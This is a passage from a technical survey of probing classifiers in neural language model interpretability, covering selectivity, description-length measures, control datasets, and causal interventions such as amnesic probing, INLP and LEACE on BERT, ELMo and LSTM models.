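where H_q(Y | R) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe q gives to the correct answer. A better probe brings the bound closer to the true value, while a deliberately weak one only underestimates it. On this view, the choice between "the vectors encode the structure" and "the probe learned the task" is a false one, because a probe can learn the task from the vectors only if they contain the information.

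Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for unknown words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had defended selectivity by pointing out that their multilayer probe often took "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural, while the linear probe usually did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so preferring the simpler probe would cause more misreadings.

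Pimentel and colleagues use fixed word vectors as the baseline instead of random labels. In theory BERT's vectors cannot do worse than these, because removing context cannot add information. Yet for Turkish parts of speech, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.23 bits with fixed word vectors. They attribute such results to limited training data, which means that even their best probes partly measured how hard the information was to extract.

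One argument for using a weak probe is that if a weighted sum can read a property, the later parts of the network, which also compute weighted sums, can probably read it too. But Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that there is no theory of when a probe is too weak to learn a task by itself. In their experiments, restricting a probe's training sometimes reversed the ranking of the representations being compared. When probes for grammatical relations had up to about 1,000 training examples, BERT's input vectors, which contain no context, beat its sixth layer. With more examples, the sixth layer was better. A probe with little data seems to learn easy cases first, such as the link between "the" and its noun, and those are clearest in the input vectors.

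The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that randomising the labels and randomising the vectors are equivalent as controls. Fixed word vectors learned from text are not random, so this result does not cover every baseline that Pimentel and colleagues used. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to measure ease of extraction.

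### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that counts both how well a probe performs and how much effort it takes to achieve that performance. If Alice and Bob both have the vectors of a set of words but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to reconstruct all the labels. She needs fewer bits when the vectors make the labels easy to predict.

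In the version called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She sends the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until none are left.

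The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose 100 labels, each with four possible values, are sent in blocks of 10, 20 and 70. The first block takes 20 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.5, the second block also takes 20 bits, and if the probability rises to 0.8, the third takes about 22.5, for a total of 62.5. With another set of vectors, the probe might still do no better than chance in the second block and reach only 0.5 in the third, for a total of 20 + 40 + 70 = 130 bits. After training on all 100 labels, both probes could have the same accuracy, but the probe on the second set of vectors would have needed more examples to reach it.

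A second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, using fewer bits for weights that need not be exact. The two versions gave similar results. Voita and Titov tested them on the ELMo part-of-speech task using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the length of the online code, in thousands of bits, for about 950,000 labels.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
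|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, and the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational code also removes unneeded units from the probe, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for the real labels and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

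Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another set of part-of-speech experiments, ELMo's first layer scored 97.8%, and a layer with random weights above ELMo's trained word vectors scored 95.7%. Their online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long, respectively. The word vectors alone needed 462,000 bits, so adding context through random weights saved 168,000 bits and training saved another 102,000. Voita and Titov emphasise compression ratios, by which the untrained network gains less than half as much from context as the trained one, but it gains more than half as much when the savings are measured in bits.

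The two measures of ease rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. Selectivity is higher for the second layer, but the code for the real parts of speech is shorter with the first. If one subtracts the length of the code for the real labels from that for the random ones, much as selectivity compares accuracies, the difference is larger for the second layer (602,000 bits) than for the first (419,000). The ranking therefore depends on whether a layer should get credit for making random labels harder to learn, and there is no obvious reason why it should when the question is how easily parts of speech can be read.

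Description length depends on the probe and how it learns as well as on the vectors. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict grammatical relations from ELMo's vectors. The context-free word vectors have 512 numbers, half as many as the LSTM layers, and did worse than the first LSTM layer at every stage of training. When Kunz and Kuhlmann duplicated each word vector to make 1,024 numbers, the doubled vectors did better than the first layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples. The duplication added no information and raised final accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%, far below the first layer's 85.7%. But the online code is shorter when a probe learns quickly from few examples, so duplicating the vectors would probably shorten it.

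## Properties that are encoded although the task does not need them

Random labels and untrained networks help to show whether a probe's success reflects something the network learned, but not whether it was useful for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a grammatical property never varied, so that it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property almost as well as they did from networks trained on data in which it varied.

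The study challenges the early assumption that a network uses whatever a probe can decode. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) had introduced ten probing tasks for sentence encodings, partly because it is hard to tell from a network's score on a complex task what information the network relies on.

### Training data in which tense never varies

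The task was natural language inference, which is to classify whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "my walrus made a noise" follows from "my walrus giggled all night". An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier predicts the answer from the two vectors, their difference and their entry-by-entry product. Ravichander and colleagues used four encoders, one of which adds up the word vectors. The other three are bidirectional LSTMs whose sentence vector is the last hidden state, the average of all hidden states, or the largest value of each entry across all hidden states.

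The full training set, MultiNLI, has 392,702 pairs of sentences. Ravichander and colleagues kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, and called the result a control dataset. If T is the correct answer and L is the property, then

P(T | L) = P(T)

because L has only one value and cannot carry information about anything. They built similar sets with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and only singular objects (43,178 pairs). For comparison, they trained the same encoders on samples of MultiNLI of equal size in which the property varied. Belinkov recommends control datasets for properties of whole sentences.

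The probes were trained to predict the tense of the main verb, or the number of the subject or object, in sentences from Conneau and colleagues. The verbs or nouns that carry the answer differ between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising them does not help. The probes were small networks with a hidden layer, so their success shows that the properties can be decoded, but not that a linear probe could decode them.

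Probing accuracy for tense from the last hidden state was 80.4% after ordinary training and 78.4% after training on the past tense alone, where chance is 50%. Across the four encoders and three properties, restricting the training data lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by at most 2.6, and it raised accuracy in two of the twelve comparisons. Ravichander and colleagues don't report the spread across random starts, so some of these differences may be noise. The restricted encoders had also learned the task. On past-tense pairs, the restricted last-state LSTM judged 63.9% correctly, compared with 61.1% for the unrestricted one and 37.9% for always giving the most common answer.

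However, the restriction fixes only the main verb's tense, and a set with only singular subjects can still contain plural objects. An encoder may need to distinguish "the newt saw a yak" from "the newt saw the yaks" to judge what follows from each. Encoding that difference could help a probe for subject number, because the subject's number is also the most common number among the nouns in 75.9% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences. The corresponding figure for tense is 95.2%. An encoder that tracked tense or number anywhere in the sentence because it helped with the task would therefore let these probes succeed.

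The sorting was also imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues identified tense and number automatically, and their method agreed with the original labels on only 88% to 89% of the probing sentences, so some present-tense main verbs probably remained in the past-tense set.

### How much came from the word vectors

All these encoders started with GloVe vectors, which someone else had already trained on a large body of text to reflect which words occur together. Such vectors tend to record tense and number. A probe of the finished encoder therefore examines the outcome of two rounds of training, and only the second involves the inference task. To separate them, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with random word vectors, which the network adjusted while it learned the task. The table gives probe accuracy for the last-state LSTM:

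| Word vectors at the start | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | property varies | 80.4% | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| Pretrained | property fixed | 78.4% | 78.9% | 72.8% |
| Random | property varies | 63.9% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Random | property fixed | 62.9% | 68.8% | 62.0% |

Starting from random vectors instead of pretrained ones lowers probe accuracy by about 16 points on tense and 9 to 12 on number, far more than holding the property constant does. These drops amount to just over half of the probes' margin above chance on tense, and between a third and a half of it on number. Much of what the probes found in the original encoders therefore depended on the pretrained vectors, regardless of what the inference task required.

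Training on inference may make these properties harder to read. Conneau and colleagues probed a bidirectional LSTM with random weights and pretrained word vectors, and reached 84.9% accuracy on tense, 84.7% on subject number and 74.7% on object number. After the same architecture was trained on inference, probe accuracy was 79.7%, 79.3% and 71.3%. Ravichander and colleagues also found lower accuracy when they trained the last-state LSTM on all of MultiNLI instead of the smaller samples. It fell from 80.4% to 74.6% on tense, from 81.5% to 71.8% on subject number and from 72.7% to 69.3% on object number.

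With random word vectors and a fixed property, accuracy is still 12 to 19 points above chance, and Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the encoders retain the properties to a large extent. But Conneau and colleagues had trained a simple classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains, and it scored 77.7% on tense, 68.9% on subject number and 64.0% on object number. The LSTM's encodings do no better on any of the three. Traces of a few frequent words in the encodings, such as "was" and "is", might be enough to explain the result. Ravichander and colleagues did not test an untrained encoder with random word vectors, so it is unclear whether the inference task contributed anything.

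The same problem affects claims about much larger models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated published probing experiments but replaced the language model's activations with fixed word vectors, which take no account of context. The fixed vectors accounted for 42% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures, whereas probes of Llama-2 had accounted for 88% to 91%. The model has a real advantage, but about half of the variation can be predicted without context.

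### A letter inserted at random

With natural sentences, it is hard to guarantee that a property is useless for the task, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the hypothesis "follows" if both strings start with the same letter. For example, "ab" follows from "a", but "ba" does not. The researchers then inserted the letter c into some strings, anywhere except the first position, and probed for its presence.

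They placed c in four different ways. In each case, a bidirectional LSTM with 200 hidden units learned the task perfectly, and a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units took the LSTM's last hidden state as input. Chance was 50.2%.

| Version | Strings that contain c | What c reveals | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | a random half of premises and hypotheses | nothing | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | premises that begin with a | the premise's first letter | 93.6% |
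| Partial | premises and hypotheses that begin with a | the first letter of each | 91.1% |
| Full | both strings, when the hypothesis follows | the answer | 100% |

The researchers trained the probe on separate strings in which c was random, so the probe could not succeed by decoding the first letter and predicting c from it.

Only the noise version shows that a network encodes something useless for the task. In the others, the network does not need c but could use it. Taken alone, the "uncorrelated" c is unrelated to the answer, but it identifies one of the two letters the network has to compare. In the partial version, as Ravichander and colleagues describe it, a network could solve the whole task by checking whether c is in both strings or in neither. They write that the network would still have to check for an initial b, but the absence of c would already show that.

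The noise result is strong evidence by itself that a network can encode properties its task does not need. The LSTM had to remember one letter from each string, but a probe of its last hidden state could also predict, nine times out of ten, whether the string contained a c. Ravichander and colleagues varied the hidden state from 10 to 600 units and found that probes did worse on smaller networks, although accuracy on the task stayed the same. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information the task does not need.

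Ravichander and colleagues say that networks "learn to encode" such properties. It may be more accurate to say that networks fail to discard them, since reading a c changes the hidden state even before training. The artificial experiment has no untrained network to test this, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared trained and untrained image classifiers in *What shapes feature representations?*. In one untrained network, linear probes identified the shape and texture of images more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Training the network to classify one of these features made the other harder to decode, but probes still identified it more often than chance.

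How much irrelevant information a network keeps depends on what else it has to do. In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024), recurrent networks trained to remember a single feature of an object kept its other features poorly, while networks trained on several features kept them much better. The length of training can also matter. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) describes networks that first gained irrelevant information and later discarded it. Ravichander and colleagues trained their artificial networks for at most ten passes through the data, so longer training might have left less irrelevant information.

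### A property can be unnecessary and still used

The experiments refute the inference that a task requires any property a probe can decode, because the noise version provides a clear counterexample. They do not show that decoded properties are usually unnecessary for the task. Ravichander and colleagues deliberately chose properties that the task could not require, so their results cannot indicate how often the task does require a decoded property.

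The study also did not test whether the networks used the properties. The data determine whether a task needs a property, but whether a network uses it depends on how the network responds when the property changes. In the full version, the task does not need c, but a network could base every answer on it. Likewise, if an encoder were trained only on past-tense pairs, changing the tense recorded in its encoding might change the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study to support the distinction between information that is represented and information that is used. The distinction is sound, but the study's evidence is about whether the task needs the information, not whether the network uses it.

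Studies that tested whether models use the features that probes find have had mixed results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relies on with those that most affect a language model's output. Few features were in both groups, but erasing those flipped the model's answers much more often than erasing features that only the probe relied on. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, erasing features that probes had found in a recurrent reasoning model had either little effect or about the same effect as erasing random features.

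A network can also fail to use a property that its task does require. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) examined recurrent networks that had to store pairs of items and recall one item when given the other. Some performed at chance, yet a linear probe could recover about 52% of the associations from their memory. These networks had stored much of the information but had not learned to retrieve it.

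### When a failed probe is informative

Ravichander and colleagues remark that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. This holds if "negative" means that the encoding lacks the property, because a decoder or classifier that receives only the encoding cannot use information that is not there. A positive result does not show whether the information is used.

But their own data show that a probe can fail to detect a property that is encoded. They trained the LSTM together with a second classifier that learned to detect c, and adjusted the LSTM to make this classifier fail. In one run on the noise version, the second classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8%, below the 51.2% it could have reached by always giving the more common answer. This result alone would have suggested that c was gone. Yet a new probe, trained separately, detected c in the same network's encodings with 95.3% accuracy,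 higher than the 90.3% reached without suppression.

This is an extreme case, because the LSTM was trained specifically to defeat that classifier. But ordinary training can also produce encodings that one kind of probe misses. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports that, on small GRUs that had learned to repeat sequences, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 1%, while a probe that was itself a GRU reached 97%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore treats the failure of every probe tried as strong evidence that a property is not encoded, though a better probe could overturn it.

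Even if a property is truly absent from the final hidden state, the network may have used it earlier. In *Compression Through Time*, Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026) studied LSTMs whose hidden states contain only −1 and 1, so their entropy, a measure of how much information they hold, can be estimated. The networks classified sequences of 150 steps. When an extra input marked the last ten steps, the entropy of the hidden state fell from 5.3 to 2.5 over those steps. A network could use a property to reach its answer and then discard it, and a probe of the final state would not detect it.

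Suppressing a property during training can provide more useful evidence that a task does not need it. In the uncorrelated version, one setting reduced the new probe's accuracy on c from 93.6% to 62.3%, while the LSTM still solved the task perfectly. Ravichander and colleagues accept the inference only in this direction, because failure to suppress a property does not show that the task needs it. For example, c was useless by construction in the noise version, but no setting brought the new probe's accuracy below 94.5%.

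## Changing or erasing a decoded property to test whether it is used

Suppressing a property during training let Ravichander and colleagues learn whether the task needs it. To find out whether a trained network uses the property, researchers instead alter the vectors that the network computes. They push a vector towards another value of the property, or erase the property from it, and then let the network continue from the altered vector. Much of this work concerns subject-verb agreement, because it is easy to specify how the output should change.

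### Nudging an LSTM towards the right verb

Giulianelli and colleagues studied an LSTM language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. It has two layers of 650 units each. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is nearer. A noun like "cars", which stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. The model passes the agreement test on a sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

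The probes predicted the number of the main verb from the model's internal vectors at each word. Giulianelli and colleagues measured their accuracy separately for sentences that the model got right and wrong, and averaged it over word positions:

| Vector | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layer, hidden state | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Lower layer, cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Upper layer, hidden state | 0.90 | 0.62 |
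| Upper layer, cell state | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The gap suggests that the model relies on the number information that the probes detect, but some sentences may also be hard for both the model and the probe. Part of the gap is also almost automatic, because the model's output layer is a linear readout of the upper hidden state. When the model prefers the wrong verb form, at least one weighted sum of that state indicates the wrong number, and a probe may have learned a similar sum.

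Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it on all the others. The sentences had five words between the subject and the verb, the third of which was an attractor. When the model got the verb right, probes trained on those five positions transferred well to one another, while probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The model therefore seems to store number in one format when it reads the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. A single probe trained on all positions can miss this change.

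When the model got the verb wrong, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the subject, and it fell below chance after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contain the subject's number. But if a probe with two possible answers scores below chance, it is still using a signal in the states, one that makes it wrong more often than right. This would happen if the states now recorded the attractor's number.

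For the intervention, they stopped the model just after the subject and altered the hidden and cell states of both layers, each with its own probe. The update moves a vector h a small step in the direction that reduces the probe's error L:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

where η sets the size of the step and was 0.5 in the experiment. For a linear probe with two answers and the usual training loss, this becomes

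h′ = h + η(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)

where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, and w₁ and w₀ are its weights for the correct and wrong answers. The step is largest when the probe is confidently wrong.

The imaginary probe for "can" and "will" from the background section misclassified the encoding (0.1, 0.3). It scored the correct answer, "can", at 0.2 and "will" at 0.5, so p, the probability of "can", is about 0.43. The difference between the two weight vectors is (3, −3). With η = 0.05, the update adds about 0.029 × (3, −3) to the encoding, changing it to (0.19, 0.21). This small change raises the probability of "can" to about 0.55, which reverses the probe's answer.

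Changing a probe's predictions in this way is trivial, but the LSTM's predictions changed too. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense variants made by substituting random words of the same grammatical type. The samples were small, so these gains amount to three more correct predictions on the 41 ordinary sentences and 18 more on the 369 nonsense variants.

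In one example, the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The intervention lowered the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44 and hardly changed that of "suggests". Predictions for the words between the subject and the verb stayed almost the same.

The result shows that the later parts of the network respond to the direction the probe found, as they should if that direction encodes number. A random nudge of the same size would not be expected to favour the correct verb. Because each nudge used the correct answer, the method is not a way to improve a model that has to find the answer by itself. Nudging towards the wrong number would have been a more demanding test, since 32 of the model's answers were correct and could have been made wrong, while only 9 were wrong to begin with.

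The experiment also doesn't show whether the model normally depends on this direction, since a network may respond to an inserted signal and still rely mainly on another. Testing for dependence requires removing the signal along this direction.

### Two units among 1,300

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, did this with the same LSTM. They set the activity of each of its 1,300 units to zero, one unit at a time, and repeated the agreement test. Two units in the upper layer stood out, one for plural subjects and one for singular subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 points:

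| Beginning of sentence | Intact | Without plural unit | Without singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing the singular unit brings accuracy close to chance when a plural noun follows a singular subject, but has little effect on sentences with plural subjects, so general disruption cannot explain the drop.

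Lakretz and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the network without these two units. The probe could still decode the subject's number for several words after the subject, but its predictions reversed at the second noun. The remaining units therefore encode the number of the latest noun. Ten of them helped when the subject and verb were close together, because removing them reduced accuracy on the easier sentences more than removing ten random units did. The network thus has two encodings of number with different roles, and an accurate probe of the whole state would not distinguish them.

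The two special units almost always encoded the subject's number correctly, even when the model chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the other units sometimes override them. If so, low probe accuracy on sentences the model gets wrong does not mean that the network has lost the subject's number, because the two units may still encode it while the rest of the state encodes the opposite number.

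To work across an attractor, the special units must keep their value from the subject to the verb. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that could control this by training a linear model to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the syntactic tree. The model explained 85% of the variation in depth, on sentences chosen so that a word's depth did not simply follow its position. Removing the most heavily weighted units together made agreement across attractors significantly worse in four of five tests, and the effect in the fifth was just short of significance.

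One of these units stays active from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to the number units open their forget gates, which preserves the stored value, and close their input gates, which keeps out the number of later nouns. This is much more direct evidence of hierarchy than an accurate probe for depth. However, the evidence for this unit's individual role comes from its activity and connections, because the researchers removed it only as part of the group.

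Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted from this mechanism that a network would fail when it had to track two subjects at once, as in "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers". The few units that carry number over a distance would be storing the number of "boys" and could not also store that of "father". An Italian LSTM with similar units behaved as predicted. It handled the outer subject-verb pair but made systematic errors on the inner one, with accuracy below chance. Italian speakers also made more errors on the inner pair, though they stayed above chance.

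### Erasing a property by projection

Removing single units works only if the property is concentrated in a few of them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase directions instead, which may involve every entry of a vector. If a linear probe with two answers has the weight difference θ, the part of a vector h that affects its decision is the part that lies along θ. Projection subtracts this part:

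h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ

Here θ·h is the weighted sum of the entries of h with weights θ. For the imaginary probe, θ is (3, −3) and θ·θ is 18. The encoding (0.9, 0.6) gives θ·h = 0.9, so the projection subtracts 0.05 × (3, −3) and leaves (0.75, 0.75). Applied to all four sentences, it gives:

| Correct answer | Before | θ·h | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| can | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.9 | (0.75, 0.75) |
| can | (0.2, −0.3) | 1.5 | (−0.05, −0.05) |
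| will | (0.3, 0.7) | −1.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| will | (−0.5, −0.1) | −1.2 | (−0.3, −0.3) |

The old probe now gives the same answer every time, and no new linear probe can separate the two auxiliaries perfectly. But a new probe could still get three of the four right by predicting "can" for everything above −0.2. Elazar and colleagues therefore train another probe on the altered vectors, project out its direction too, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer. This algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), comes from earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues. In the example, a second projection would leave (0, 0) for every sentence and destroy everything else the encoding contained. Real vectors have more dimensions, but repeated projection can still remove other information from them.

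Elazar and colleagues tested the method on BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries. They erased one property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%. The probe accuracies and word-prediction scores are in per cent:

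| Property | Most common answer | Probe | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
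| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence of use is clearest for part of speech, because erasing it harms word prediction far more than random removal does. A probe can read the two phrase markers well, yet erasing them slightly improves word prediction. For grammatical relations, random removal does almost as much damage as erasure, so the drop from 94% to 7% is little evidence that the model uses them.

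BERT's errors after erasure are further evidence that it uses part of speech. When it had to predict hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. It often predicted nouns or verbs in place of grammatical words, as expected if it lacked information about which kind of word was required.

### Did probe accuracy predict the damage?

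Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy for a property does not correlate with the property's importance for the task. Over the six properties, the rank correlation was close to zero (8.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, p = 0.871). *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that, across several kinds of language model, results on syntactic probes did not explain performance on targeted tests of syntax.

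The correlation from amnesic probing is weak support for this conclusion, because it depends heavily on how one measures probe performance and damage. The 93.5% accuracy on named entities is only 7 points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve, while the 76% on grammatical relations is a gain of 65 points. Ranking the properties in the same table by this gain instead of raw accuracy gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage. Using raw accuracy but counting only the damage beyond that of random removal gives 0.58. With only six properties, none of these correlations is reliable.

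The phrase markers are still a counterexample to the inference that a model uses every property a probe can read, but only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues erased the markers from earlier layers while BERT was predicting hidden words, accuracy fell somewhat, most of all for the middle layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and leave them readable in the last layer, where they are no longer needed.

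### Following grammatical number through BERT

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, chose a task that a model can solve only with the property they erased. BERT had to choose the form of a hidden verb, which requires the number of its subject. At each layer, Lasri and colleagues used INLP to erase number either from the subject's vector or from the vector at the position of the hidden verb. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

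| Layer | Number erased at the subject | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions from these layers lowered performance by at most 1 point. BERT therefore uses the grammatical number information that linear probes find, but this use varies by layer. The subject's number remains almost perfectly readable in the last four layers, but erasing it there has no effect, presumably because the rest of the network already has that information.

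A probe can decode number at the hidden verb well before layer 9, but erasing it from those earlier layers also has almost no effect. This is probably because later layers can recover it from the subject or other words, so the result does not prove that BERT does not use the number stored at the verb.

The probes also showed that a direction that works for one kind of word may not work for another. Erasing the directions found on nouns did no harm at the verb, and erasing those found on verbs did none at the noun. A joint linear probe could decode the number of both nouns and verbs perfectly, but erasing its directions had little effect at the verb. The joint probe therefore did not identify the encoding that BERT relies on when it chooses the verb.

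Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to trace how information gets from the subject to the verb. Performance fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb position from attending to the subject, and by up to 40 when they stopped every word from doing so. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

McCoy and colleagues did not try erasure on their question-forming networks, but it would be informative there too. In the GRU without attention, removing the main auxiliary from the encoding should damage copying but might leave the first word of a question unchanged.

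### Removing too much or too little

Erasure can remove too little or too much. It removes too little if the property survives in a form that the linear probes miss but the network can use. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes of later layers still recovered it, scoring only 6 to 13 points lower than before. Erasure removes too much if the erased directions also carry something else, such as a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role.

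Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a property had also removed other information. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered to 93% or more for part of speech and named entities, which suggests that little else of importance was missing, but to only 74% for grammatical relations. Retraining can itself repair some of the damage, however, so even a full recovery would not prove that only the target property was erased.

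Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with a second set of probes, trained on separate sentences. They again used BERT and subject–verb agreement. An intervention on the subject's number has high completeness, C, if the new probe then reads the intended value, or nothing in the case of erasure. It has high selectivity, S, if a probe for another property, the number of the noun just before the verb, gives the same answer as before. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.) Reliability combines the two:

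R = 2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is 0. One with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

Every method improved on one measure by doing worse on the other, and none was reliable at all layers. Erasure was far less reliable than counterfactual intervention, which changes a vector from one value to another, for example from singular to plural. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. Canby and colleagues conclude that the known faults of erasure don't count against interventions in general. Their findings support moving a vector towards a specific value, as Giulianelli and colleagues had done.

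However, the second set of probes was trained on normal vectors but used to check altered ones. If an intervention produces vectors unlike any that BERT computes by itself, the probes' predictions may be as unreliable as the model's output.

### A gentler way to erase

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the amnesic probing study with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection works without training a probe. For each value of the property, it takes the average vector of the words with that value, subtracts the average of all other words, and removes the resulting direction. LEACE removes the same number of directions and is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

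All the methods left a linear probe with little or no advantage over always giving the most common answer. Their effects on word prediction were very different. Each cell gives accuracy after erasing the property, followed by accuracy after removing as many random directions, compared with 94.1% for the unaltered model:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
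|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal now did more damage than erasure for two of the three properties, so the original finding for fine part of speech did not replicate. The finding does hold with the two newer methods. Their results also show that most of the damage in the original experiment was unnecessary for erasing the property. Removing grammatical relations with these methods lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 or more with INLP.

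The failure to replicate probably has more to do with the random control than with part of speech. In the repeated experiment, INLP applied 765 projections for fine part of speech and 779 for grammatical relations, to vectors with only 768 entries. The control used the same number of random directions, which leaves almost nothing of a vector. The directions INLP learns overlap, so they remove less. In a version with hidden words, 738 learned directions reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. Matching the number of projections therefore made the control too harsh.

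Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured how much each method distorted the vectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After INLP, the average similarity between the altered and original vectors was 0.31 for grammatical relations and 0.37 for fine part of speech. With the newer methods it was at least 0.80. Higher similarity reduces the risk that the model fails only because its input is unusual, though a vector can be close to a normal one and still be unlike any the model produces.

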